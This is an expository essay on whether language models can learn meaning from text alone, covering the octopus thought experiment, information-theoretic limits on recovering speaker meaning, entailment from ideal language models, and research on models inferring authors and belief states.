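### Too little meaning or too little data

The octopus has two handicaps. It receives only word forms, and it receives them from only two people, who have mostly talked about their evenings and have never mentioned a bear. Either handicap might explain why it fails A. To find out which matters, we would need a second octopus that had tapped every cable in the world and read many accounts of people fending off animals. We might also want to know how B would do if he could see but had never seen or heard of a bear.

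Bender and Koller say that the amount of form doesn't matter, because people keep having new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But this assumes that O can only memorise. Grammar also covers infinitely many sentences, and Bender and Koller themselves report evidence that language models learn much of it, including subject-verb agreement. A learner that can generalise about grammar might also be able to generalise about replies. It would take experiments to find out, because the story can't settle it.

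Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares O to an astronomer. Early astronomers watched lights move across the sky without knowing why, and Kepler worked largely from observations that Tycho Brahe had already made. They got from data to theory partly by preferring simple explanations, and O could likewise look for the simplest account of the islands that would explain the messages. In his questions for students, Guerzhoy suggests that O might match words about tides to the tides it feels. He also asks whether, if that counts as cheating, constants such as π might serve instead, since they are the same under water as on land.

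The analogy is helpful, but it makes the octopus's task look easier than it is. An astronomer sees the planets' light and knows from daily life what motion is, while O has to guess what coconuts are without ever having seen one. The simplest theory of a set of messages may also be only about the messages, not the things they describe. Bender offered a harder version in 2023. You are alone in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time, and somebody has removed every book that contains a picture or a word in another language. People asked how they would learn Thai tend to suggest strategies such as finding the translation of a book they know well. Bender observes that only the strategies that bring in outside information work. Guerzhoy's π example also depends on outside information, because O has to know some geometry before it can recognise the number.

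Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has given a clear reason why O's task is impossible, and his best evidence is the failed prediction about arithmetic. He cites a 2023 experiment that taught small transformers to add. Michael reports that GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, could already do sums in 2020 and, with some coaxing, give reasonable advice about bears. So Bender and Koller were wrong to say that no pure language model could do sums. But arithmetic is about the most favorable case for Guerzhoy, because a page of correct sums contains both the questions and the answers, while a page about coconuts doesn't contain the objects it describes.

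GPT-2's wrong answers were weak evidence because, as Michael points out, its training rewarded plausible web text, which can include a story in which somebody gets a sum wrong. But he doesn't think that GPT-3's better answers refute Bender and Koller. They used the bear to illustrate what O lacks, and claimed only that a system trained on form would fail some sufficiently sensitive test. A model trained on official advice about bears may just be repeating it.

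This defence makes the argument too hard to refute. If the claim is only that some test would expose the model, then passing any particular test doesn't disprove it. Bender and Koller see this difficulty in the case of translation. They write that if models trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as accurately as models trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Michael warns against using this as an excuse to ignore all evidence, and he gives the same warning to people who take GPT-2's blunders as proof.

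*Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) accepts that enough data and parameters could in theory produce a system indistinguishable from a human over a wire, but doubts that scale alone is a realistic way to do it. It regards behavioural tests as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, so researchers may also have to look inside the system. The strong claim that word forms alone cannot teach meaning would then depend partly on what researchers find and whether they are willing to call it meaning.

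The weak claim is more defensible, but it applies to people too. The Bender lecture includes an exchange in which A wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks B if it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B thinks she should take the umbrella, and B replies that he didn't say that. A was part of the conversation and knew exactly what B's word meant, but she still drew a conclusion that he would not admit to. She learned this by telling him her conclusion and hearing his answer. A model training on the transcript can learn from that answer if the transcript includes it, but the model can't ask B anything further, just as a historian reading a dead person's letters can't question the person who wrote them.

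## How much of a speaker's meaning can be recovered from the words

Bender and Koller argued that word forms carry too little signal to teach a model what speakers mean, but they did not measure how much signal there is. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) treat this as a probability problem and derive a limit on how often anyone can identify what a speaker meant from the words of one message, however much text the guesser has read beforehand.

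### The bits that context supplies

Cheng and Cotterell describe communication with three variables, which are the speaker's intended meaning M, the utterance U and the context C. C covers everything except the current utterance, including who is talking, what they can see and what they have already said. The speaker chooses words to suit both M and C, and the listener, who is assumed to share C, infers M from U and C.

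As before, H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely possibilities amount to 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions settle which one is true, and the figure is lower if some are likelier than others. H(M | U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who knows only the words, and H(M | U, C) is what remains for someone who also knows the context. The difference between them is what the context contributes once the words are known, written I(M; C | U):

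$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

People usually understand each other, so Cheng and Cotterell expect H(M | U, C) to be small. If so, context would settle nearly everything the words leave open.

Suppose a woman at a dinner table asks "Got gum?" Going by the words alone, she is equally likely to be asking about the friend she is talking to, the friend's husband, or either of their two children, so the uncertainty about her meaning, H(M | U), is 2 bits. Anyone at the table can see which of them she means, so given the context as well, the uncertainty, H(M | U, C), is zero.

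Theorem 1 converts missing bits into a limit on accuracy. Suppose a reader guesses the meaning from the words and is right with probability p. We could then tell her the true meaning in two steps. We say whether her guess was right, which takes at most H₂(p) bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p. If she was wrong, we say which of the other meanings is correct. With |M| possible meanings, that takes at most log₂(|M| − 1) bits. Together, the two steps have to cover all the uncertainty that the words left:

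$$H(M \mid U) \le H_2(p) + (1-p)\log_2(|M|-1)$$

This is Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Cheng and Cotterell rearrange it into

$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log_2(|M|-1)}$$

Since p appears on both sides, the ceiling is the largest p for which the inequality holds. With four people and 2 bits missing, the only p that works is 0.25, which is how often the reader would be right if she picked one of the four at random.

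Now suppose the woman's previous sentence was "The children aren't allowed any." That leaves the two adults, so 1 bit is missing and the best guess is right 50% of the time. But the formula, still set for four possible meanings, gives a ceiling of about 81%. It takes account of how many bits are missing but not how the probability is spread, so the ceiling is sometimes higher than anyone can reach. One bit would also be missing if one person had an 81% chance and the other three had about 6% each, and then the best guess would be right 81% of the time. Applying Fano's inequality to the two adults alone lowers the ceiling to 50%.

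### Why more training text does not raise the ceiling

A model computes its internal state from the utterance. Computation can lose information about what the speaker meant but cannot add any, so the uncertainty that remains given the internal state is at least H(M | U), the uncertainty that remains given the utterance itself. The proof holds however the model learned to process utterances, so it covers both a perfect learner with infinite text and a model trained on labelled examples of what speakers meant.

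Training can help a model get closer to the ceiling. Suppose 70% of the people who ask "Got gum?" mean the person they are talking to, and each of the other three candidates accounts for 10%. Then about 1.36 bits are missing and the ceiling is 70% accuracy. A model trained on many conversations could learn to guess the listener every time and reach that ceiling. Training on more conversations would not help with the other 30% of cases, because the input would still be the same two words.

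The paper's title refers to learning human language, but this result is narrower. A native speaker who found "Got gum?" on a scrap of paper wouldn't know whom it was about either, and we wouldn't conclude that she had failed to learn English. The theorem limits what a reader can recover from a message, so it bears on Bender and Koller's weak claim, that text gives no access to what a speaker meant on a particular occasion. It also makes that claim a matter of degree, since the upper limit is close to 100% when the meaning depends little on context. The theorem doesn't address their strong claim, that text cannot teach even the standing meaning of words.

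### Ciphers, subtitles and colour chips

Experiments can expose a mistake in a theorem's proof or show how loose its limit is. Cheng and Cotterell began with six invented languages, each with 10 meanings, 10 contexts and 15 one-symbol utterances. Ten of the utterances each have a fixed meaning. The other five work like a cipher with the context as its key. Utterance 11, for example, has meaning 3 in context 2 and meaning 4 in context 3, so someone who doesn't know the context learns nothing from it.

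The languages differ in how often speakers use the cipher. If speakers use it 60% of the time, the best possible guesser is right 46% of the time, while the formula gives a ceiling of about 66%. In all six languages, the accuracy of a small network trained to guess meanings from utterances did not exceed the formula's ceiling.

For a test on real language, Cheng and Cotterell used Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the listener will know who is meant, so the Mandarin for "have gum?" is a complete sentence. Each of the dataset's 904,996 short utterances has exactly one pronoun, which is dropped in 20.3% of them. The dataset also records the correct pronoun for every gap. The task was to choose the right pronoun out of 12.

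The experiment used six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Three were text models and three had also learned from images. Cheng and Cotterell fed them subtitle lines one at a time and trained small networks to predict the pronoun from the models' internal states. They compared the results with a simple rule that copies the pronoun if the line contains one and otherwise guesses "I". The rule scored 0.85 and the models did little better. The paper gives the ceiling as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another.

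The models fell far short of the ceiling on the only difficult lines, those with dropped pronouns. These scores understate that gap because about four lines in five contain the answer. If copying always works on the lines that contain it, a score of 0.85 means getting about 26% of the dropped pronouns right, while 0.94 would mean about 70%.

Cheng and Cotterell count only 13 possible forms of utterance (the 12 pronouns and "dropped") and seem to have calculated the ceiling from these forms alone. The models process whole sentences, which contain further clues. A question about gum, for instance, is more likely to concern "you" than "I". If a larger model scored 0.96, it would exceed the published ceiling without contradicting the theorem. The experiment's more useful finding is that models of this size made so little use of the rest of the line. The three models that had learned from images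 had no clear advantage, which is unsurprising because they too were given only the words.

The last experiment reused a game in which two people look at the same three colour chips. One describes a chip, perhaps as "Darkish red", and the other clicks on the one she thinks he means. Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. They gave the models the description without the chips and trained small networks to locate the colour in a three-dimensional space with coordinates from 0 to 1. They calculated that at most 70% of guesses could land within 0.2 of the right colour, and every model scored below that. The human listener's task was much easier because she only had to choose between three chips, whereas a person given only the description would be in the same position as the models.

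The proof for colours is weaker than the proof for a finite list of meanings, such as pronouns, because it uses an extra step that can fail. It places markers throughout the colour space, at least twice the permitted error apart, and assumes that any guess within the permitted error of the true colour will be nearest to the right marker. This fails when a description narrows the colour down to a tiny patch across the border between two markers. A guess in the middle of the patch is then always close enough, but it doesn't show which marker is nearer to the true colour. The 70% is therefore better treated as an estimate than as a proven limit.

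### Who is subject to the ceiling

People who have only the words face the same limit as models. Cheng and Cotterell assume that Chinese speakers can easily supply the missing pronouns in context, but they report no test of people who saw the lines without context. Such a test would show how much of the models' difficulty comes from the missing context and how much from the models themselves.

A model that reads a whole document also has part of what Cheng and Cotterell call context, because C includes the earlier conversation. We can split C into D, the text that came before the utterance, and S, the situation outside the text. The contribution of context then splits as well:

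$$I(M; C \mid U) = I(M; D \mid U) + I(M; S \mid U, D)$$

In the gum example, context supplies 2 bits, one from the sentence about the children, which a model could read, and one from seeing whom the woman is looking at. Across ordinary writing, I(M; S | U, D) measures how much a text-only reader must miss. Feeding in subtitle lines one at a time can't measure this quantity, because it removes the earlier dialogue along with the pictures. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of adding context to future work.

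How much is missing probably varies a lot between kinds of writing. Encyclopaedia writers expect strangers to read their articles, so they have to put most of what a reader needs on the page. The nurse wrote "Don't do it" for readers who had seen the post she was answering. The Dolma corpus stores each comment separately, which discards part of D.

A reader of a finished document can also look ahead. If the next line is "No, but the kids might", the woman was probably asking about the friend. The people at the table hadn't heard that line when she spoke, but they could have asked her whom she meant. Cheng and Cotterell leave out such questions because their model of communication covers a single message in one direction.

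Their experiments provide little evidence about the leading models of 2026 because they lacked the computing resources for models above 14 billion parameters. They think stronger models might come closer to the ceiling. They also note that, as with any probe, decoding a meaning from a model's internal state doesn't show that the model uses it.

The theorem also applies to facts about authors. In the earlier example of nurses and students on a forum, reading a post left 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a nurse or a student wrote it. By Fano's inequality, no model can then guess correctly more than 90% of the time. So a model may be unable to tell what an author meant by a remark and still do well at guessing her profession.

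### A language with a hidden number

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) uses a different argument to reach an impossibility result. It examines whether a learner can work out which expressions in a language have the same value. The learner may ask whether any two expressions are equal in a given context, and always receives a correct answer. These answers stand in for the tests programmers write in their code, such as a line stating that the square of 7 is 49. The proof therefore builds on the assumption that authors tend to assert what is true, and strengthens it by assuming a source that is never wrong.

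For some languages, this is enough. Suppose every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as "2+6" always equals 8. The learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order, ask whether each one equals "2+6", and record the position of the first match. Any other expression that equals 8 will lead to the same position, so the learner can check whether two expressions are equal by comparing their positions. The procedure might take an extremely long time, but it always finishes.

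Recovering meaning from words alone breaks down when the values of expressions depend on something hidden. One example is a family of short programs, each of which prints whether a number n is less than another number m. Every program states its own n, but none of them states m, which may be infinite. The learner has to work out when "n is less than m" has the same value as "true". Suppose it asks about various values of n up to a million and is told "the same" every time. These answers fit both an infinite m and m = 1,000,001. The learner must treat the two cases alike, so in one of them it will be wrong about larger values of n. Asking more questions doesn't help, because some larger finite m will always fit the answers too.

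This standard is strict, because the learner fails if it makes a mistake for any n. If n can never exceed a million, the learner can find out what it needs to know about m in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. A person who didn't know m would also fail if n had no limit. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* compares m to a cryptographic key. It suggests that a similar result probably holds for natural languages, but does not claim to have proved anything about them.

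Cheng and Cotterell point out that their paper and the 2021 paper reach similar conclusions by very different methods. But both results start by withholding something the meaning depends on, either the context or the number m. We could learn more about English from this agreement if we knew how much English sentences depend on things readers cannot see.

Wu, Merrill and colleagues tested the 2021 ideas on actual networks in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022). They trained a model of about 87 million parameters to predict the next token in statements such as "(true and false) = (false or false)". "True" and "false" never appeared alone on either side of an equals sign, so no statement directly gave the value of an expression. The model still evaluated new expressions with 97% accuracy. A probe of its internal state predicted whether two new expressions were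 equal with 98.8% to 100% accuracy, depending on the kind of probe.

They then changed the rules so that "not" could reverse the meaning of "true" or "false" elsewhere in the expression. The probe's accuracy fell to between 80% and 83%. Meanings that depended on context were harder to learn but still learnable, though here all the context was in the text.

The probe did no better than chance unless the training data included statements that an expression equals itself. People writing ordinary prose have little reason to make such statements.

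Wu and colleagues also tested English sentences such as "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". Replacing his name with "the first person in space" can make the sentence false if she doesn't know that he was the first. Replacing "Lao" with "the official language of Laos" in "He speaks Lao" doesn't affect whether the sentence is true, whatever anyone believes. When a sentence combined the two kinds of clause, probes of GPT-2-XL and BERT-large did no better than chance, about 50%, at classifying whether a replacement preserved the meaning. Both models were old by 2022, so the result does not show what current models can do.

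### What truthful and concise authors reveal

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove a more hopeful result in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. A perfect model of what people write would contain information about which sentences entail which, provided the writers behave in certain ways. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but not the other way round.

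The simplest case assumes that authors pick sentences at random from those they believe. Suppose a third of authors have no cat, a third have one and a third have two, and that the language has only three sentences: "I have no cat", "I have a cat" and "I have two cats". Only owners of two cats ever say "I have two cats", and they choose it half the time. The chance that a two-sentence text consists of "I have two cats" followed by "I have a cat" is

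$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{12}$$

"I have two cats" followed by "I have a cat" has a probability of 1/12, the same as "I have two cats" twice, because anyone who says they have two cats also believes they have a cat. "I have a cat" followed by "I have two cats" also has a probability of 1/12, but "I have a cat" twice has a probability of 5/12, since the owners of one cat can say nothing else. Merrill and colleagues prove that for authors like these, x entails y exactly when the text "x, y" is as likely as "x, x", a test someone could apply without knowing what a cat is.

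Real authors don't choose true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore turn to what they call Gricean speakers, after Paul Grice, who try to be informative and brief. If the speaker believes w and has already said x, the probability of y is

$$p(y \mid x, w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, I(y \mid x; w) - c(y)\big)$$

Here I(y | x; w) is how much y adds for a listener who has heard x, c(y) is the cost of saying y, which may simply be its length, and α sets how much weight informing the listener gets. The listener is supposed to take in everything the first time, so the speaker gains nothing by repeating herself. For such speakers, x entails y if and only if

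$$\frac{p(x, y)}{p(x, \text{end})} = \frac{p(y, y)}{p(y, \text{end})}$$

where "end" means that the text stops. The right-hand side measures how likely a speaker is to repeat y rather than stop, although repetition adds nothing. If y is just as unlikely after x, then y must add nothing there either, so x already implied it. An erratum, which the later test of the theory describes, adds an exception: a pair of sentences that almost contradict each other can also pass.

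Estimating these probabilities by counting would take an enormous amount of text. Merrill and colleagues calculate that four-word sentences would need about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly the number GPT-3 was trained on, and ten-word sentences about 10¹⁷. A language model could avoid counting by generalising from similar sentences, and even a simple model did this with some success in a tiny artificial language. But the test uses the probability of saying the same sentence twice. Writers rarely do this, so training does little to penalise a model for estimating that probability badly, and Merrill and colleagues doubted that the neural models of the time could pass the test.

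They also prove a more general result with a much weaker assumption about authors. If any two candidate accounts of which sentences entail which would lead authors to write at least one text with a different probability, then the full set of text probabilities determines which account is right. However, the proof gives no method for finding that account, and there may be no practical one. The probabilities are also shown to determine only how sentences relate to one another, so Bender and Koller could accept the result and still say that the learner has no idea what a cat is.

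### When authors repeat themselves

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real language models, ranging from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They used each model's probabilities to calculate the score for pairs of English sentences that people had labelled for entailment. The score distinguished the entailed pairs from the others well above chance, though not perfectly. However, the direction was mostly the reverse of what the theory predicts: a sentence should be less likely when the previous one already implies it, but the models usually gave it a higher probability.

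Models that were better at predicting ordinary web text tended to show the reversed pattern more strongly on the general collections of sentences. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the pattern strengthened sharply after about a billion tokens of training. So the models had learned something related to entailment, but the theory was wrong about how authors behave.

Merrill and colleagues searched books, Wikipedia, news, online answers and restaurant reviews for sentences that the previous five sentences already implied. By their rough calculation, writers who avoided redundancy would produce at most a few such sentences in every 100,000. The actual rate ranged from about 200 in 100,000 on Wikipedia to 1,900 in 100,000 in one collection of news. About 44% of the examples were repetitions, and 36% were summaries or conclusions. One reviewer complains that his beer came with a lemon in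 it, then stresses that it was a lemon, not an orange. Another describes watery, salty oysters at length before saying that they were rather disappointing.

One explanation is that authors repeat important points in case readers miss them. Merrill and colleagues worked out a version of the test that repeats the first sentence several times, which should cancel this effect. The result was still reversed, so they considered explanation as the cause instead. A conclusion is easier to take in after the reasons for it, so an author may well write the conclusion even though the reasons already imply it. This could account for the reversal, but it does not yet predict where the reversal will occur. For example, sentence pairs that depend on "and" or "or" mostly followed the original theory.

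Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors in the models' probabilities could also have produced the reversal. Such errors are less likely to be the full explanation, because the corpus search found the redundancy in people's own writing. A sentence that adds no facts about the oysters can still show that the reviewer is summing up, and a model that had learned this would predict the sentence more easily.

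## How predicting words can require inferring their author

The main reply to critics such as Bender and Koller is that predicting text well involves working out what kind of person is writing. The argument starts from the fact that a training corpus mixes together documents, mostly unsigned, by writers who differ in things like whether they spell "colour" with a "u" and whether they think nursing is a calling or a trap. A model can learn to expect a habit that most writers share without telling them apart, as when it learns that most reviewers sum up at some point, but other habits vary from writer to writer.

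### Two writers and a lorry

Suppose A and B each wrote half the documents in a corpus, and every document mentions colour once and then a goods vehicle once. A writes "colour" 90% of the time and B does so 10% of the time. Otherwise they write "color". A calls the vehicle a "lorry" 80% of the time and B does so 5% of the time. Otherwise they write "truck". For each writer, the choice of vehicle word is independent of the spelling of "colour".

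A new document contains "colour" and is about to name the vehicle. Bayes' rule gives the chance that A is writing it. The rule multiplies each author's share of the corpus by the probability that this author would have written the text so far, then scales the results to add up to one:

$$P(A \mid \text{colour}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

The best forecast averages the two authors' habits, using these probabilities as weights:

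$$P(\text{lorry} \mid \text{colour}) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.725$$

A predictor that ignored the spelling would have to give "lorry" its average probability across the whole corpus, 0.425. If "lorry" comes next, that predictor's loss is 1.23 bits, which is 0.77 bits more than the 0.46 bits for the predictor that used the spelling.

Using the spelling sometimes makes the forecast worse, as when A writes "colour" and then, unusually, "truck". But the gains outweigh the losses:

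| Words in the document | Share of documents | Forecast using the spelling | Forecast ignoring it | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour, lorry | 36.25% | 0.725 | 0.425 | 0.77 |
| colour, truck | 13.75% | 0.275 | 0.575 | −1.06 |
| color, lorry | 6.25% | 0.125 | 0.425 | −1.77 |
| color, truck | 43.75% | 0.875 | 0.575 | 0.61 |

Weighted by how often each case occurs, the saving is 0.29 bits per vehicle. Training therefore pushes a model towards making this saving.

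With any number of authors, and any text w₁ to wₜ, the same reasoning gives

$$P(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)\, P(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t, a)$$

The first factor in the sum is how probable author a is, given the text so far. The second is how probable the next word is if a is the author.

Even if a model has only learned which words go together, in this example it has learned a pattern that comes from differences between the authors. "Colour" and "lorry" appear in the same document 1.71 times as often as they would by chance. The logarithm of that ratio, their pointwise mutual information, is 0.77 bits, exactly the saving in the first row of the table. The association disappears if we look only at A's documents or only at B's, because neither author tends to combine the two words. It exists because two people with different habits wrote the corpus.

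### Keeping a table or keeping a tally

The formula gives the best forecast but doesn't specify how a predictor arrives at it. A table with the entry "after 'colour', give 'lorry' 0.725" would give the same forecast as reasoning about authors. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) presents this as a choice between two statistical descriptions. If a story opens in a bar, the setting can affect a word many sentences later. We can describe this as a long-range dependence between words, or suppose that each document has a hidden context that shifts the probabilities of all its words. The paper adopts the hidden context for its mathematics, but the text itself doesn't require that choice.

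A predictor that tracks the author has to store much less than one that uses a table of word combinations. Suppose a document contains 20 words that, like "colour", come in a British and an American version. These words can combine in 2²⁰, or about a million, ways, and a table would need an entry for each one. A predictor that tracks the author needs only a running tally. "Colour" adds log₂(0.9/0.1), or 3.17 bits, in favour of A, and "lorry" adds log₂(0.8/0.05), or 4 bits. Together they make the odds 144 to 1 that A is the author. The tally also works for combinations that never occurred in the training text, for which a table would have no entry.

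Such a tally is a simple case of an inferred author, meaning information in a model's internal state about what kind of writer would have produced the text so far. The tally grows faster when the candidates differ more. But even if each word favours the true author by an average of 0.05 bits, 200 words bring the odds to about 1,000 to 1.

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked out a more general version. They wanted to explain why a model given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" will continue with "Polish", though nobody trained it to do nationality exercises. They assumed that every training document has a hidden "concept" that governs its words, and that the model predicts by averaging over concepts as in the formula above. They proved that the right concept comes to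 dominate as examples accumulate, provided each example favours it by more than the error introduced by the prompt's unnatural format. Small networks they trained on artificial documents learned from examples in this way, and the hidden concepts in the training data were crucial. But the mathematics doesn't require the concept to be a person, and in the Curie example it is something like "encyclopaedia biography", which is a kind of document.

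### Andreas's encyclopaedia

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) applied the argument to authors' minds. The paper claims that current models, while predicting words, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. It also claims that these representations influence what a model writes next, much as a person's state of mind influences what she writes.

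He reasons backward from a text to its causes. People's beliefs and desires lead them to intend to communicate something, and that intention leads to words. Suppose a text begins by claiming there is good evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone has written this, so counts of what usually follows won't help much. To continue the text plausibly, a predictor needs some estimate of what else a person who believes this would believe.

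Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopaedia. A third of its authors, the A-types, accept one set of propositions. Another third, the B-types, accept a different set. The rest, the O-types, accept everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article consists of propositions that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no indication of who wrote them, and trained a small network to predict them.

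He then trained a probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token. The probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy in articles it had not seen, which may be about as high as any reader could score. If each token is one proposition, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an O-type has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing all five propositions from the same set, which would make his article so far look like the work of an A-type or a B-type. The best possible accuracy would then be 97.9%.

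To check whether the network used this information, Andreas averaged its internal states over articles by A-types and had it write starting from that average. It produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise. Without this intervention, 31% of its articles were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type and 36% only with an O-type, close to the equal shares in the training data.

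The encyclopaedia shows that a model can learn to infer an author's type from unlabelled text, but the conditions are very favourable. There are only three types of author, and articles differ systematically only by their author's type. Andreas acknowledges that real people don't write lists of propositions, and that real corpora also contain text shaped by emotion, text written with no particular intention and text produced by machines.

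His best example from a larger model is an experiment by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans. They asked questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prompt introduced a Professor Smith who wanted to answer truthfully, and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Neither prompt contained the answers, so the model evidently had some correct information that it used more often when the text seemed to come from a careful author. It still got many questions wrong as Professor Smith, so some of the information was missing or hard to bring out.

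### A number that followed reviewers' opinions

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) had reported a natural example several years earlier. The researchers trained a network to predict the next byte, roughly one letter, in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without giving it the star ratings. The network summarized the text so far in 4,096 numbers, and one of them varied with whether the reviewer was pleased.

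Radford and colleagues sorted film reviews into favourable and unfavourable with 92.30% accuracy by setting a cut-off for that single number. A classifier using all 4,096 numbers reached 92.88%. When they held the number at its positive or negative extreme while the network wrote, it produced reviews with the corresponding tone, though one of the negative ones opens with "Great little item." *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2025) reports a reproduction in which the sign was reversed and high values meant displeasure, so the direction of the scale seems to be an accident of training.

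Andreas treats this number as a representation of something the reviewers intended to convey, which is fair, but that intention is easy to detect. A conventional classifier that learned from labelled reviews by counting short sequences of words scored 91.87% on the same film reviews. The experiment is interesting because the network learned to separate happy customers from unhappy ones only as a way to predict letters. It had learned mainly about people who shop on Amazon. On reviews of restaurants and other businesses, it did slightly worse than a simple word-sequence classifier trained on the full dataset, perhaps because product reviews rarely mention hospitality or atmosphere.

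### The prediction that text would not reward guessing at minds

Three years after the Amazon experiment, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, including Andreas, predicted in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020) that models would not learn much of this kind. They sorted training data into five widening scopes: small corpora, the internet, sight and sound, physical action, and social interaction. They argued that only social interaction would make forming hypotheses about people's identities and mental states an efficient way to reduce prediction errors. On this view, even a robot with cameras and arms would lack the right training signal until it had to interact with people.

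They gave two reasons. Neural networks can fit almost any pattern, so they are unlikely to learn that there are people, events and causes unless something biases them towards it. And the training loss is an average, so common patterns outweigh rare ones.

The arithmetic about lorries shows that the signal exists, but not that it is strong or that training will find it. Bisk and colleagues have a point about its strength. Suppose one group of people writes one document in 10,000, and recognising them lowers the loss by half a bit per word in those documents. The average loss over the corpus then falls by 0.00005 bits per word, and almost any other improvement would lower it more. The group would still supply 300 million tokens to a corpus the size of Dolma, so a model would have plenty to learn from once it had made the larger improvements.

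Whether networks settle on hidden causes without a special bias is something that researchers can test directly, if they invent the hidden cause themselves.

### Belief states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated training text from small hidden Markov models, so they knew exactly what an ideal reader should conclude from any sequence. They use "belief state" to mean the ideal reader's probabilities over the hidden states, given the tokens so far. The probabilities of A and B after "colour" are also a belief state, although the hidden state there is the author, who stays the same throughout the document.

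One of their illustrations is a source that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then the result of a coin toss. Two readers tune in at an unknown point. One sees "01" and can be sure that a coin toss comes next. The other sees "10", so either the 0 was the toss and the next token is 0, or the 1 was the toss and the next token is 1. These two cases are equally likely, so both readers should give 0 a 50% chance of coming next. But the reader who saw "01" can be certain that the token after that will be 0, while the other should give it only a 25% chance. A predictor that kept only its forecast for the next token would lose this difference and make a worse forecast one step later.

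So the theory predicts that a well-trained network will retain distinctions that don't affect its prediction of the next word but could affect later ones. This would mean that keeping track of a writer's politics through a paragraph about the weather could help the network predict what the writer says afterward.

In one experiment, the source had three hidden states. A reader's belief about the current state is three probabilities that add up to one, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. The points that an ideal reader can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the source's tokens, then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers of its internal state to the triangle. The mapped points formed the same fractal, which had emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences and fitted the map again, every point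 landed near the centre of the triangle.

Another source emitted two random bits followed by a third that depended on whether the first two were the same. For this source, many different beliefs lead to the same forecast for the next token. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Differences in next-token forecasts explained much less, with an R² of 0.31.

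Shai and colleagues briefly apply the framework to people. A model that has learned about many users still has to infer from the text which user is writing and what state that user is in. This resembles the distinction between a writer's lasting traits and passing states, except that the model only needs to separate users who write differently. They suggest that the theory could predict how quickly a model adapts to a new user, but they did not test this. Their sources had three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. They showed that the beliefs were present in the network, but did not test whether the network used them.

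### From invented sources to personas

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for the same thing in six openly available language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q ...", from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed for the purpose. They didn't train the language models on these artificial sources, so the models had to infer both how each source worked and its current hidden state.

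The models' forecasts improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes could recover the belief states, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief at the last ten letters with one from a different sequence. The model's forecast moved towards what the new belief implied, but inserting a random belief did not do this.

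The results from Balcells and colleagues call for caution, partly because they picked sources that these models could predict well. The model they studied most closely typically predicted only about as well as a simple rule that looks at the last four letters or so, although its internal state contained enough information to do better. A belief state also includes the forecast for the next token, so changing the belief changes that forecast too. The researchers could not settle whether the rest of the belief affects predictions further ahead.

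*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tested a pretrained model on personas, which are closer to real people than letters from an invented source are. Each of the three personas, one of them a psychopath, was defined by first-person statements that such a character would make. For each persona, the experimenters averaged the model's internal state over long lists of statements to get a reference point. They then showed the model statements one after another and expressed its internal state as a blend of the reference points. By the end, the correct persona's share of the blend averaged 0.96. Because the shares had to add up to one, this shows only which of the three personas the model's state resembled most, and it might resemble some unlisted character more. There is also no correct answer to compare the result with, as there was for the letters,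 because nobody knows what an ideal reader should believe about personas.

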